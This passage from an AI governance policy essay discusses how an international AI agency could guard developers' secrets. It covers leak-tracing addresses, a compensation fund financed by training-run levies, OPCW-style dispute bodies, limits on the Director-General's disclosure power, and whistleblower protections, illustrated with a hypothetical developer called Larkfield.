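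Nobody knows how many thefts of chemical companies' secrets went unnoticed, but an AI agency could design its files to make thefts easier to detect. For example, it could put a unique contact email address in each copy of Larkfield's report. If a hacker sent a fake invoice to one of those addresses, the agency could tell which copy had leaked. This wouldn't catch a thief who only read the figures, but it costs almost nothing and can't mislead an honest inspector.

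### Paying for what can't be returned

The OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff, so a company harmed by a leak has to seek compensation under its own country's law. The American law that protects Calder Inks is a better model than the OPCW's rule, because once a company has supported its claim well, the government has to disprove it. An AI agency should set up a compensation fund that applies the same rule to companies in every country. The fund should also cover leaks by member governments, which the American law does not.

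Developers could pay part of the cost through a levy on training runs. Larkfield's run used 43.2 million chip-hours and cost about $86 million, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A levy of 1% of that cost would raise less than $1 million. A fund built from such levies could compensate a developer for the early disclosure of a release date, but not for the theft of a model worth billions. Member governments would have to guarantee larger claims, and they are more likely to agree if the agency never holds any models.

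Fixed payments for each leaked field would avoid long arguments over what a secret was worth. They would also stop a company from blaming the agency for all of a rival's success. Larkfield could claim for the leaked number of chips, but not for sales lost to a competitor's better model. A payment won't restore the secret, so companies would still judge the agency mainly by how little it asked them to reveal.

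Someone must also settle disagreements. In the draft treaty, a government that receives a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't resolve the complaint, an Executive Council of 15 governments could decide by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on it. This speed would suit an AI agency, but rival governments should not see Larkfield's secrets in order to decide whether someone had leaked them.

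The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission is a better model for judging disputes, because its experts serve as individuals. An AI version should let companies bring cases, and it should be able to order payments from the fund and stop a disclosure before it happens. If Larkfield learned that the agency was about to send the company's chip count to another government, a judgment six months later would come too late to keep the number secret.

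### Danger that the public should know about

All these rules could hide a dangerous model as effectively as they protect a trade secret. In July 2026 a UN panel of scientists warned that validating the safety of AI "largely depends on developer goodwill", The Stack reported. If an agency tests models and keeps the results secret, the public has to rely on the agency's goodwill too.

The draft would let the Director-General of the ISIA publish details when this "may be necessary" to reduce the risk of human extinction. The agency needs some power of this kind, because asking a government for consent could take too long, and the government might refuse in order to protect its leading company. But the draft leaves the decision to one person, and "may be necessary" is a low standard for a disclosure that can't be reversed. Publication could also create the danger it was meant to prevent, for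 example if the details described how a model helped to design a virus.

The agency could separate the warning from the details. The Director-General could announce immediately, without anyone's permission, that Larkfield's model had failed a test of whether it would help with biological weapons and that people should not use it. Two members of the independent commission would have to agree before the agency published how the model failed, and they could answer within a day. Governments and companies that needed the details to protect themselves could receive them before publication under secrecy agreements.

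Much of the general information about AI progress doesn't need protection. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that leading companies in the United States and China probably already understand how computation, data and model design affect capabilities across the industry. If so, the agency could publish industry-wide trends without helping anyone catch up. It should also publish the number of runs it checked, the checks it missed and the leaks it found.

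Employees may see a danger before the agency does. *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It would protect people who report violations in good faith and cancel any secrecy clause in their contracts that would prevent such reports. It covers reports to any member government as well as to the ISIA, so a Larkfield engineer could give a rival country's government evidence containing trade secrets and still be safe from prosecution. A narrower rule would protect reports to the agency and to the engineer's own government. The agency's inspectors also need an independent channel, so that an inspector who thinks a certificate is wrong can take the evidence to the commission. If the agency did nothing for 30 days, an engineer or inspector could tell the public about the danger but could not publish the code.
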